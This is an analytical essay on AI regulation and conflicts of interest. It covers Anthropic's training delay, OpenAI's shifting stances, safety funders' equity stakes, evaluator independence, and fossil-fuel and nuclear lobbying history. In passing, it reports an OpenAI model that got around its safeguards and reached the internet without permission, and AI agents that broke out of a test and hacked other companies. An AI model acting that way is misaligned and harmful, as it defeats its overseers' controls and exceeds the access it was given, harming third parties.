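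On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

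Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. Olle Häggström, a long-standing critic of the race, had compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he concluded that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison. He supposes that the most dangerous abilities might be only six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

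The cost of these steps depends mainly on what Anthropic's competitors do during the delay. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic earns about $90 million a day, or $3.8 billion in six weeks. Most of that money comes from models it already sells, so a delay would not stop it. If the delay reduced sales by a tenth for six weeks, Anthropic would lose about $380 million, or 0.03 percent of its value on the first day of trading. But if a competitor took the lead in those weeks and Anthropic's value fell by 5 percent, its shareholders would lose more than $60 billion.

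Investors do not seem to have expected the delay to be a large financial sacrifice for Anthropic. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below the offering price the week before. This is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading in a volatile share and other news may have moved the price.

Anthropic also benefits, because fixing security problems protects a business as well as the public, and Amodei himself says that a reputation for responsibility helps recruit staff. He says that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

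The timing counts against the idea that the warnings were only marketing for the share sale. Anthropic announced that it would delay its next product eleven days after trading began, when it already had the investors' money. A company that had been frightening people only to sell shares would have had little reason to do this. Anthropic's founders and staff do still have an interest in publicity, because they own most of their shares and will want a good price for them.

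Real concern, combined with a reluctance to risk the company's lead, explains these voluntary steps better than a plan to profit from regulation does. Anthropic has made sacrifices it can probably bear and has asked for a law before it makes larger ones. A longer wait, continued even as a competitor overtook Anthropic, would be much harder to explain by self-interest.

### OpenAI's changing requests

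A company's early call for regulation can be a poor guide to its later positions. Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader and a licence would have been one more obstacle for competitors trying to catch up. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In May 2025, when competition was much stronger, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. A company that supports strict rules only while it is ahead would probably act this way, but so would a company adapting to a new president who disliked regulation.

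In 2026 OpenAI changed direction again. It delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own. According to Lotz, they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Brockman had funded candidates who favoured light regulation over the previous year.

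By then, in Karpf's view, Anthropic was beating OpenAI "at its own game". A limit that preserved the companies' current ranking would help Anthropic and hurt OpenAI, so a wish to protect the lead cannot explain why both asked for one. Both could have wanted relief from the cost of racing, and both could have been afraid of what they were building. OpenAI may also have endorsed a slowdown because it did not expect one to happen, in which case it gave up nothing by agreeing.

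## Do the funders of AI safety work have stakes of their own?

The independent evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every AI company depend on donations, as do many of the researchers and campaigners who want stricter laws. Some of their largest donors own shares in Anthropic, or owned shares until they gave them to a nonprofit.

### What the funders own

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the biggest funder of nonprofits that work on AI safety. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organization has given away $7 billion across all its causes, most of it from the couple's fortune, and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

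Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's first investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. According to a New York Times article reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), he and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit. The shares are now worth billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

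Some funders of AI safety work may have a stake in Anthropic through their own foundation, Good Ventures. Bass (2026), a critic who accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, wrote that the foundation's Anthropic shares had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. That growth is plausible, because Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. American private foundations must publish tax returns that list their investments, so outsiders should be able to check the figure.

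Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, also invested in Anthropic's first funding round. He gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He has said he would give more if he could sell his shares in private companies more easily. It is unclear how much of Anthropic he still owns.

Three foundations with no special focus on AI safety bought Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that the Ford Foundation spent $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. The foundations hoped to gain a voice in how companies develop AI.

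Anthropic's own donors could soon give far more than any of these. The table uses the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. Its estimates come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which collected them from TechCrunch, the Associated Press and Anthropic's filings.

| Source of money | Approximate value | Who decides where it goes | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic, which owns the fund | No timetable yet |
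| Shares pledged by staff, with the company's matching shares | $70 billion | Individual employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| 80 percent of the seven co-founders' shares | $118 billion | Each founder | After a lock-up of up to a year, if the founders keep their word |

The pledge by Anthropic's founders is the largest commitment and the least certain, because they may revoke it. They would also lose little influence by giving their shares away. In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) found that a founder who donated 98 percent of their shares could still help decide how to use a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote.

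Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promises that no equity in the Public Benefit Fund will pay for lobbying or political donations. The board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported is the $83 offering price. At $124.50 a share, the company would be worth 50 percent more and the fund could grow from 5 to 7 percent of it, which would more than double the fund's value.

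The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has an even larger stake. AI Coachella Valley (2026), a local briefing service, valued the foundation's stake of about 26 percent at roughly $220 billion in June. At OpenAI's November valuation, the same percentage would be worth $325 billion before dilution.

### How can a donor who gains nothing be biased?

A donor who gives shares to a foundation can no longer profit from them, but the foundation can. If it needs the money for grants, its staff have a reason to want the share price to rise.

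Suppose a foundation owns $8 billion of shares in one AI company, has no other money, and gives away a tenth of its assets each year. If a law that slows AI development cut the share price by 20 percent, the foundation's annual budget would fall from $800 million to $640 million. The lost $160 million would have paid for four grants the size of the $36 million grant that Coefficient gave Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in November 2025.

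Even a selfless foundation might then oppose the law. If its staff believe that every $1 billion of grants lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point, they would expect losing $1.6 billion of shares to raise the chance by 1.6 points, and would support the law only if it lowered the chance by more than that. But if their grants are a tenth as effective as they think, the law needs to lower the chance by only 0.16 points to be worthwhile, and they will oppose some laws that would have made people safer. Nobody can measure how much a grant reduces the risk of catastrophe, and people who choose grants for a living have an obvious incentive to believe their grants are effective.

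Anthropic's matching scheme strengthens this interest for its staff. About half of them take part, according to Canelakes, and the company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges. Suppose the engineer with 100,000 shares pledges half of them and Anthropic adds 150,000. If a bill then cuts the share price by 5 percent from $87.64, the engineer loses about $219,000 on the 50,000 shares they keep, while the charities they chose lose about $876,000. An engineer who cares about those charities has a reason to oppose the bill beyond the loss on their own shares.

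The conflict is sharpest at the OpenAI Foundation, because it can stop OpenAI from doing something dangerous. An expert told Fortune (2026) that state attorneys general require the foundation to focus on safety and security, and that it has a veto on those matters. If a veto lowered OpenAI's value by 5 percent, the foundation could lose about $16 billion, eight times what Coefficient expects to give away this year. The foundation's directors might reasonably think that a serious accident would cost it more. The same expert thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change their agreement if the foundation's powers made OpenAI's shares hard to sell.

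Giving shares away may not undo a bias the donor already has, just as closing the portfolios in Jha and Shayo's experiment did not undo the change in people's views. Moskovitz had owned part of Anthropic for about four years before he transferred his shares, and had known its founders and supported their aims. No experiment has tested what happens to the views of people who give a stake to a cause they care about.

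Grant recipients learned from FTX's collapse in 2022 to worry about depending on one company. The exchange's charitable fund stopped paying, and its bankruptcy lawyers tried to recover grants already made. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that charities, including Coefficient, still have this in mind. It also quotes the argument that nobody could reclaim gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole industry failed. But a charity that had hired staff in expectation of further gifts would still have to dismiss them if the gifts stopped.

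### The case for owning AI shares on purpose

Some funders think a foundation worried about AI should own AI shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise, and the foundation will have more money when it is most needed. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran analysed this kind of strategy in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019) and called it mission hedging. Similarly, a foundation that fights pollution might buy oil shares because an oil boom would increase both pollution and the foundation's income.

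Suppose AI is equally likely to advance slowly or quickly, and a foundation has $1 billion to invest. In a broad fund, the money is worth $1 billion either way. In AI shares, it becomes $0.2 billion if progress is slow and $1.8 billion if it is fast, so the average is also $1 billion. If a dollar does three times as much good when progress is fast, the foundation can expect to do 40 percent more good with the AI shares.

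The result reverses if fast progress makes a dollar less useful. A safety researcher takes years to train, and money that arrives a few months before a dangerous model may be too late to train anyone. If a dollar did only a third as much good when progress was fast, the foundation would do 40 percent less good with the AI shares than with the broad fund. Tallinn accepts that his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety works poorly if very powerful AI arrives soon, because he cannot sell shares in start-ups quickly enough.

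The hedge also fails if the share price falls as the danger rises. A serious accident at Anthropic could destroy much of the value of its shares just when safety groups most needed money. A competitor might also take the lead, so a mix of AI and chip companies would be a better hedge than one developer. Someone who wants only the hedge can buy publicly traded shares in Nvidia or Alphabet without taking a board seat.

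Critics object that investing in an AI developer speeds up the progress the investor fears. Buying shares from another shareholder does this only slightly, if at all. The Ford Foundation's $5 million, for example, went to FTX's creditors. But Moskovitz and Tallinn invested directly in Anthropic before it had a product. Tallinn replies that venture capital firms would have supplied the same money, perhaps on better terms for the company. He also says he needs to be richer in the situations where AI progresses fastest. He concedes that investors known for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

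His reply is convincing about the money, because investors have since been eager to give Anthropic tens of billions of dollars. It is less convincing about recruitment. Anthropic needed researchers who were worried about AI, and a venture firm's investment would not have reassured them. Tallinn hesitated for this reason and discussed the investment with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before making it.

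The computer scientist Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and thought that owning shares might bias what he believed and said about the company. His second reason applies to mission hedging generally. Roth Tran's strategy assumes that a foundation can own a company's shares and still oppose the company as firmly as before, which is difficult if self-serving bias affects foundations as it does people assigned a side in a lawsuit.

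### Are funders too soft on Anthropic?

People who want to halt AI development suspect that these funders go easy on Anthropic. They argue that this can happen without anyone giving an order, because Anthropic's staff share an employer, friends, information and a financial interest, and so will rarely favour groups that want to shut down the company. Nonprofits, they say, know this and moderate their statements. One reply is that Anthropic's staff hold many different views, and that employees of drug companies sometimes donate to groups that criticise the drug industry. The July statement on pacing AI partly supports that reply, because the staff who signed it disagreed about whether to slow down at all.

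Coefficient has personal ties to Anthropic as well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined the company. Joe Carlsmith, who led a research team at Open Philanthropy, left for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says that he showed the essay to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, but that he was speaking only for himself.

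Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said Coefficient also shares many interests with the OpenAI Foundation, which has hired one of his colleagues. But Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to distribute much of the new money. If so, Coefficient's funding will depend on Anthropic's share price through its future donors, even if Moskovitz's shares went elsewhere.

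The best evidence against the charge is what Moskovitz told The New York Times when Anthropic's shares began trading: "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." Someone who wanted the highest price for the shares would be unlikely to say that on the day. However, he was criticising the race and every company in it, and a funder could do that while sparing Anthropic more specific criticism.

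### Do they buy alarm?

Opponents of regulation make nearly the opposite charge. Bass argues that Anthropic's rising share price funds more warnings about AI. In his view, these warnings raise the price further by advertising Anthropic's models and building support for rules that would protect it from competitors. He includes METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, in this cycle and concludes that neither can judge Anthropic independently.

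Parts of this argument do not fit the facts. Berger says that his organisation took up AI safety about ten years ago, before Anthropic existed. METR's website lists many supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient. It does list the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so some of METR's money may come from Tallinn. Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose editor, Shakeel Hashim, attacked Anthropic's draft bill as far too weak. If the warnings persuaded governments to slow AI down, Anthropic's shares would probably fall, as AI shares did after Amodei's September essay.

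Bass is right that funding for safety work will tend to grow with the industry if it comes from AI shares, which is the intended effect of mission hedging. This is a sensible precaution if the warnings about AI are true, but otherwise it funds needless alarm.

Grant records show the growth. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI's progress and computing power, lists gifts from Coefficient of $8.5 million in April 2025, $2.7 million in March 2026 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The last is nearly twice as large as all the others since March 2025 combined. By September, Coefficient had already given more than twice as much in total this year as in all of 2025. Bass's theory would predict this increase, but a funder reacting honestly to a year in which AI agents broke out of a test and hacked other companies would also give more.

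Researchers could test how owning AI shares affects funders by comparing those who own them with those who do not. If the shares make funders lenient, owners should give a smaller proportion of their money to groups that criticise Anthropic by name or want a halt, and that proportion should have fallen as Anthropic's value rose. If the shares make funders alarmist, owners should favour groups that predict catastrophe over groups that measure AI's abilities, such as Epoch. Both could be true, since a funder might pay for warnings about AI in general but neglect criticism of Anthropic in particular, much as OpenAI's staff spoke more freely about the AI race than about their own employer.

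### Company money in policy research

AI companies also fund policy research directly. In August 2026 OpenAI chose 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI, which will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reports that the recipients include the conservative American Enterprise Institute, the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute, the Tax Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The cash averages about $71,000 per project, too little to make an established think tank dependent on OpenAI.

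The questions a funder chooses to support matter more than the amount it gives. OpenAI invited proposals through one of its own policy documents, and Salvaggio (2026) criticised it for funding research that would advance the ideas in that document. The American Enterprise Institute will study how AI disrupts work, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design a new system of benefits. Both subjects deserve study, but they rest on the assumption that AI will transform the economy. They concern how the government should adapt, and leave out whether OpenAI should slow down or pay for accidents. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described this kind of agenda-setting.

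Gifts in kind are easier to overlook. In 2026, OpenAI gave MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety research, access to ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the gift at an estimated $120,000, and MATS deserves credit for publishing the figure.

Some groups refuse corporate donations. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has not accepted any since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. A group with this policy has to rely more on foundations, some of which also own AI shares. The group would have to ask its donors what they have invested in to know whether its income depends on the industry.

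### Evaluators

A donor's stake matters most when the recipient evaluates a company the donor partly owns. METR does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it had never taken payment from a developer for an evaluation, although developers give it free access to their models. This practice is stricter than Anthropic's draft bill, which would have let developers pay their evaluators.

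Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own equity in the company they examine. Anthropic gives six METR staff members access similar to an employee's and cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish, so readers have more reason to be cautious about what their reports leave out.

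Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before these terms appeared that METR was too close to the company to check it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated. Evaluators may be more reluctant to embarrass friends than shareholders, and a ban on donations and equity does not address social ties.

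The essay's other objections concern power. METR has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. Six people cannot inspect the work of 5,300, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be tactful even if it receives no money. A law guaranteeing access, as Amodei has proposed, would remove that reason. The government could also charge all developers a fee and choose the evaluators itself, so that they depended on neither the company they were judging nor a donor who owned part of it.

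## Why did fossil fuel companies hold off regulation when the nuclear industry could not?

AI investors have enough money at stake to have a strong reason to fight regulation, but that does not guarantee they will win. By the 1970s, American fossil fuel and nuclear companies both had allies in Washington and billions of dollars invested in assets meant to last for decades. Congress has never passed a limit on the country's carbon dioxide emissions. Over the same period, nuclear regulation became much stricter, and utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors and ordered no new ones for about three decades after 1978.

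Fossil fuel companies held off the rules that threatened them most and nuclear companies did not, but this contrast does not hold for all regulation. Coal plants have to limit the pollution that causes smog and acid rain, and for its first twenty years the nuclear industry had a regulator whose job included promoting it.

### What Exxon knew and what it said

Between 1977 and 2003, scientists at the oil company Exxon (ExxonMobil from 1999) reported 16 projections of global warming in seven internal memos and five scientific papers. Twelve of the projections came from models that they had built or run, usually with academic partners. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared the projections with the temperatures that followed. They found that 63 to 83 percent matched the observed warming within the margin of error, depending on the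 method of comparison. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C across 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

ExxonMobil's leaders told the public something different from what the company's own scientists had concluded. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ if carbon dioxide reached 600 parts per million instead of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C. The company's scientists had also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, and the UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it. In 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying that the uncertainties were too large to determine the human role.

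Executives may have convinced themselves, out of self-serving bias, that their own scientists were wrong. But a 1988 memo proposed that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect, so at least part of the message was deliberate. Exxon's scientists published some of their projections in journals, where few voters would see them, while the company reached the public through executives' interviews and through advertisements in The New York Times.

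Supran and Oreskes disclose interests of their own. Both have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell fossil fuel shares. Supran and colleagues also had a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which had paid for journalists to investigate Exxon. These are good reasons to check the study, and anyone can do so by comparing an old graph with later temperatures. Their interests would matter more if the study relied on their judgement of what Exxon's executives privately believed.

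### How the industry paid for doubt

Many other companies joined Exxon in opposing regulation. In 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition, which became the largest American business group opposing mandatory cuts in emissions. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs its history from tax records, congressional testimony and internal documents. The coalition grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years. On average, oil and gas groups made up only about 15 percent of its members, while electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up 45 percent.

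The coalition argued throughout its existence that the science was too uncertain, that cutting emissions would cost too much, and that poorer countries would have to make cuts as well. In December 1995 its own scientists told it that nearly all the sceptics' scientific arguments were false. It nevertheless joined a public attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter in which the UN panel reported a human influence on the climate. Governments still endorsed the panel's report the following summer, and BP left the coalition a few months later. After that the coalition relied mainly on the economic argument. An economist who had worked on its studies later said that they had intentionally neglected the costs of doing nothing.

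Companies also funded groups that campaigned under their own names. The sociologist Justin Farrell collected 40,785 texts that organisations in the climate debate published between 1993 and 2013. According to the World Economic Forum (2015), some themes, such as the idea that climate change is a natural cycle, became more prominent among sceptical groups that received corporate money. As with tobacco-funded research, the companies may have changed what these groups wrote or picked groups that already agreed with them. Either way, readers would have seen more doubt about climate change than scientists had.

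Brulle told Grist that the coalition "achieved enormous success". It got what it wanted. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. That autumn, the coalition and its allies launched a $13 million advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that required rich countries to cut emissions. President Clinton's government signed the treaty anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush withdrew in 2001. According to talking points for White House staff who met the coalition that June, Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you."

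It is less clear how much of this the coalition caused. The 95 to 0 majority must have included many senators who would have voted the same way without lobbying. In 1998 the coalition's members declined to pay for another large campaign because they thought the Senate would block the treaty regardless. Officials about to meet a friendly lobby group also have a reason to flatter it. If the coalition did have a large effect, it spent little to achieve it. Its recorded spending from 1994 to 2001 was $8.3 million, about what Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores in one primary (though a dollar bought more in the 1990s).

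### What lobbying did to one climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill allows a more precise estimate. It would have capped American emissions at 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and let companies trade permits to pollute. The House passed it in 2009, but it died in the Senate the next year.

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) tried to measure how much lobbying had reduced the climate bill's chances of passing. They first had to find out which companies stood to lose from the bill. They did not want to rely on the companies' own statements, so they used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law. The price of a bet showed how likely this seemed on a given day. If a company's shares tended to fall when that price rose, investors expected the bill to hurt the company.

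Meng and Rode estimated how much the bill's passage would change the value of every listed company that had lobbied on it. For example, if a company's shares fell by 0.5 percent relative to the rest of the market when the bill's chances rose from 40 to 50 percent, a rise from 0 to 100 percent should cut its value by about ten times as much, or 5 percent. They compared these estimates with lobbying records and found that companies with more to gain or lose had spent more. They then used a model in which each company chooses its spending to suit its own interests to estimate how all the spending together had changed the bill's chances.

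According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent. Gabbatiss (2019) explains in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* that earlier research had put the worldwide climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion. Meng and Rode count 13 percent of that, about $60 billion, as the expected cost of the lobbying.

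The companies that expected to gain from the bill spent more on lobbying than those that expected to lose, but their spending had less effect per dollar. Contrary Magazine's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* lists General Electric ($53.7 million) and the utility PG&E ($49.7 million) as the biggest spenders among the expected winners, and FedEx ($35.8 million) and Boeing ($27.7 million) as the biggest among the expected losers. Chevron, one of the largest oil companies, was an expected winner, so the fight over the bill did not simply pit fossil fuel companies against everyone else.

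In an earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, Meng estimated that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion. Lowering its chances by 13 percentage points was therefore worth about $19.5 billion to their shareholders. Companies on both sides together had spent about $700 million. The climate damage was three times as large as the shareholders' saving, but it was spread across billions of people, many not yet born, so Olson would have expected the shareholders to win.

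The estimate has weaknesses. Some of the money may have been spent on lobbying over other bills, since FedEx, for example, was also fighting a change in labour law. The study left out private companies and campaign groups, which accounted for about 14 percent of the spending. The BP oil spill, the rise of the Tea Party movement and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy all affected the bill's chances in ways that are hard to separate from lobbying. Even if the estimate is right, the bill would have had a 45 percent chance of failing without any lobbying.

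Meng and Rode suggest that the firms that stood to lose from the bill may have organised better or known more about its effects, but their data could not show which. These firms also had an easier task, because a major bill has to pass the House and then usually needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and opponents only have to stop it once. Fossil fuel companies could carry on as before if Congress did nothing.

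### The government's partnership with nuclear power

Nuclear companies needed the government to act, and at first it was eager to. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, governments backed nuclear power as a source of prestige, energy independence and growth, according to the Tony Blair Institute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to own reactors. It also made one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. These duties conflicted when the commission's engineers found a fault that would delay a reactor.

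Companies still hesitated, because a single accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 a government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for one accident at $560 million and had the government pay $500 million of it. Victims of the worst accident could have recovered at most 8 percent of their property losses. Congress later kept the cap but moved the cost to reactor owners, who would now together have to pay roughly $16 billion. Reactor owners accepted licensing and received protection from liability, a bargain that would also suit a purely selfish AI developer.

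The partnership broke down in the early 1970s. A federal court ruled in 1971 that the commission had to assess the environmental effects of new plants far more thoroughly. Some of the commission's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work, and critics argued that the commission could not police an industry it was promoting. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the commission and gave its safety work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC tightened its rules after a fire at an Alabama plant in 1975, and again after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979.

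Congress had to pass a new law to limit carbon dioxide, but the NRC could change the requirements for a nuclear plant without one, even when the plant was half built. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) describes how such changes led to large cost overruns, because citizens can protest and regulators can add requirements after approving a plant. Delay itself was also expensive. At 10 percent interest, a debt of $1 billion grows to $1.8 billion if a plant takes six years to open and to $3.1 billion if it takes twelve.

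### How much of the decline did regulation cause?

Reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, the year of the first oil crisis. Until then, American electricity use had doubled roughly every ten years, and utilities planned for this to continue. Over the next ten years it grew by only about a quarter. A utility that no longer needed the reactor it had ordered would have wanted to cancel it under any safety rules, and utilities cancelled some coal plants too. High interest rates gave them another reason to cancel, especially for reactors, which cost a lot to build and little to run.

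The industry's own decisions had also made reactors more expensive. In the 1960s manufacturers sold several plants at fixed prices that turned out to be far below cost, which misled buyers about what later plants would cost. Companies then moved to much larger designs before they had gained much experience with small ones.

More recent projects suggest that regulation is only part of the problem. Makarin and colleagues report that the estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and that two utilities in South Carolina abandoned similar reactors in 2017. The NRC had licensed all four under a newer process meant to settle safety questions before construction. Incomplete designs and inexperienced suppliers caused many of the delays. Makarin and colleagues also cite an estimate that regulation costs an average plant around $60 million a year. Interest at 7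 percent on the money spent on one of the Georgia reactors would be about $800 million a year.

Supporters of looser rules can reply that safety requirements account for much of the cost of building a reactor. They can also point to China, where recent reactors took four to six years and about $2 billion each to build. This is strong evidence that reactors can cost less. It is weaker evidence of how much regulation contributes to the difference, because Chinese companies also have cheap state loans, lower wages and a steady series of orders for similar plants.

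Regulation probably turned a sharp downturn into a much longer decline. Utilities cancelled so many reactor orders in the 1970s because demand was weak and loans were expensive, but they were slow to order reactors again even when interest rates fell. A plausible reason is that they feared another rule change halfway through construction and could instead build gas plants in about two years.

### Did oil and coal money turn people against nuclear power?

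Some supporters of nuclear power instead blame the financial interests of fossil fuel companies. Reactors competed with coal, oil and gas, so these companies stood to gain if the public rejected nuclear power. According to Makarin and colleagues, the fossil fuel industry had lobbied against investment in nuclear power since the 1950s.

Some fossil fuel money did go to groups that opposed nuclear power. Robert O. Anderson, who ran the oil company Atlantic Richfield, helped pay for the founding of Friends of the Earth in 1969. The Sierra Club, another environmental group, took more than $25 million from people in the gas industry between 2007 and 2010. In the late 2010s, oil and gas trade associations openly campaigned against state subsidies for ageing reactors in Pennsylvania.

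The claim that this money created the opposition is conjecture. Anderson's gift is a poor example of a plot to protect oil, because Friends of the Earth sued in 1970 to stop the Alaskan pipeline his company needed. The Sierra Club had opposed new reactors since 1974, more than thirty years before the gas money arrived, and it spent that money on a campaign against coal. The Pennsylvania campaign was real, but it came four decades after utilities stopped ordering reactors.

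Oil companies also invested in nuclear power. Exxon made reactor fuel, Gulf Oil part-owned a reactor manufacturer, and Kerr-McGee mined uranium. Oil generated only about a sixth of American electricity in the early 1970s, and far less by 1986. Coal companies and coal miners had a much clearer interest in stopping reactors.

The most systematic evidence comes from Makarin and colleagues, who looked at what changed after the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986. They found that:

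- Fossil fuel companies gave more money to members of Congress. After Chernobyl, the same member tended to vote against nuclear power more often after receiving more of this money. There was no such pattern before the accident.
- American newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising began to publish more articles against nuclear power than other papers did. The amount of advertising itself did not change much.
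- British members of Parliament whom miners' unions sponsored became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. They were not more likely than others to raise other questions of public safety.

The British result is the most convincing because general concern about safety is unlikely to explain it. But the unions were defending miners' jobs against a government that wanted to weaken the unions, so these speeches show the influence of workers' interests as much as companies'. In the American voting data, cause could run either way, since donors may have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. Qian and Wang call the evidence from the two legislatures "suggestive" in the abstract of *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power Investment*, another version of the project, and that seems about right. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on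 Nuclear Energy Investment*, also from this project, found that nuclear growth slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Lobbying could explain that, but countries with plenty of cheap coal or gas also had less need for reactors.

None of this can explain why American orders stopped, because that happened years before Chernobyl. Reactors often took ten years or more to build, so those that opened in the 1980s had mostly been ordered by the early 1970s. The number of new reactors would therefore have fallen sharply around 1990 even without the accident. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) interprets the data as showing that Chernobyl ended reactor construction in the United States, but Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* warns against blaming the accident. Fossil fuel interests may have helped keep American nuclear power from recovering,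 and may have done more harm in countries that were still ordering reactors.

If they did, the harm could be very large. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the worldwide slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution. They warn against taking the figure literally, and they could not subtract the benefit of a lower risk of meltdowns.

### Which industry does AI resemble?

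AI shares some features with each industry.

| | Fossil fuels | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Almost every household and business | Electric utilities | Hundreds of millions of people and many businesses |
| Substitutes | Few cheap ones until the 2010s | Coal and gas, which produce the same electricity | Human workers and older software, or a rival's model |
| Accidents | Climate damage is gradual and has many sources | Rare, sudden and traceable to one plant | Some harms are sudden, others gradual |
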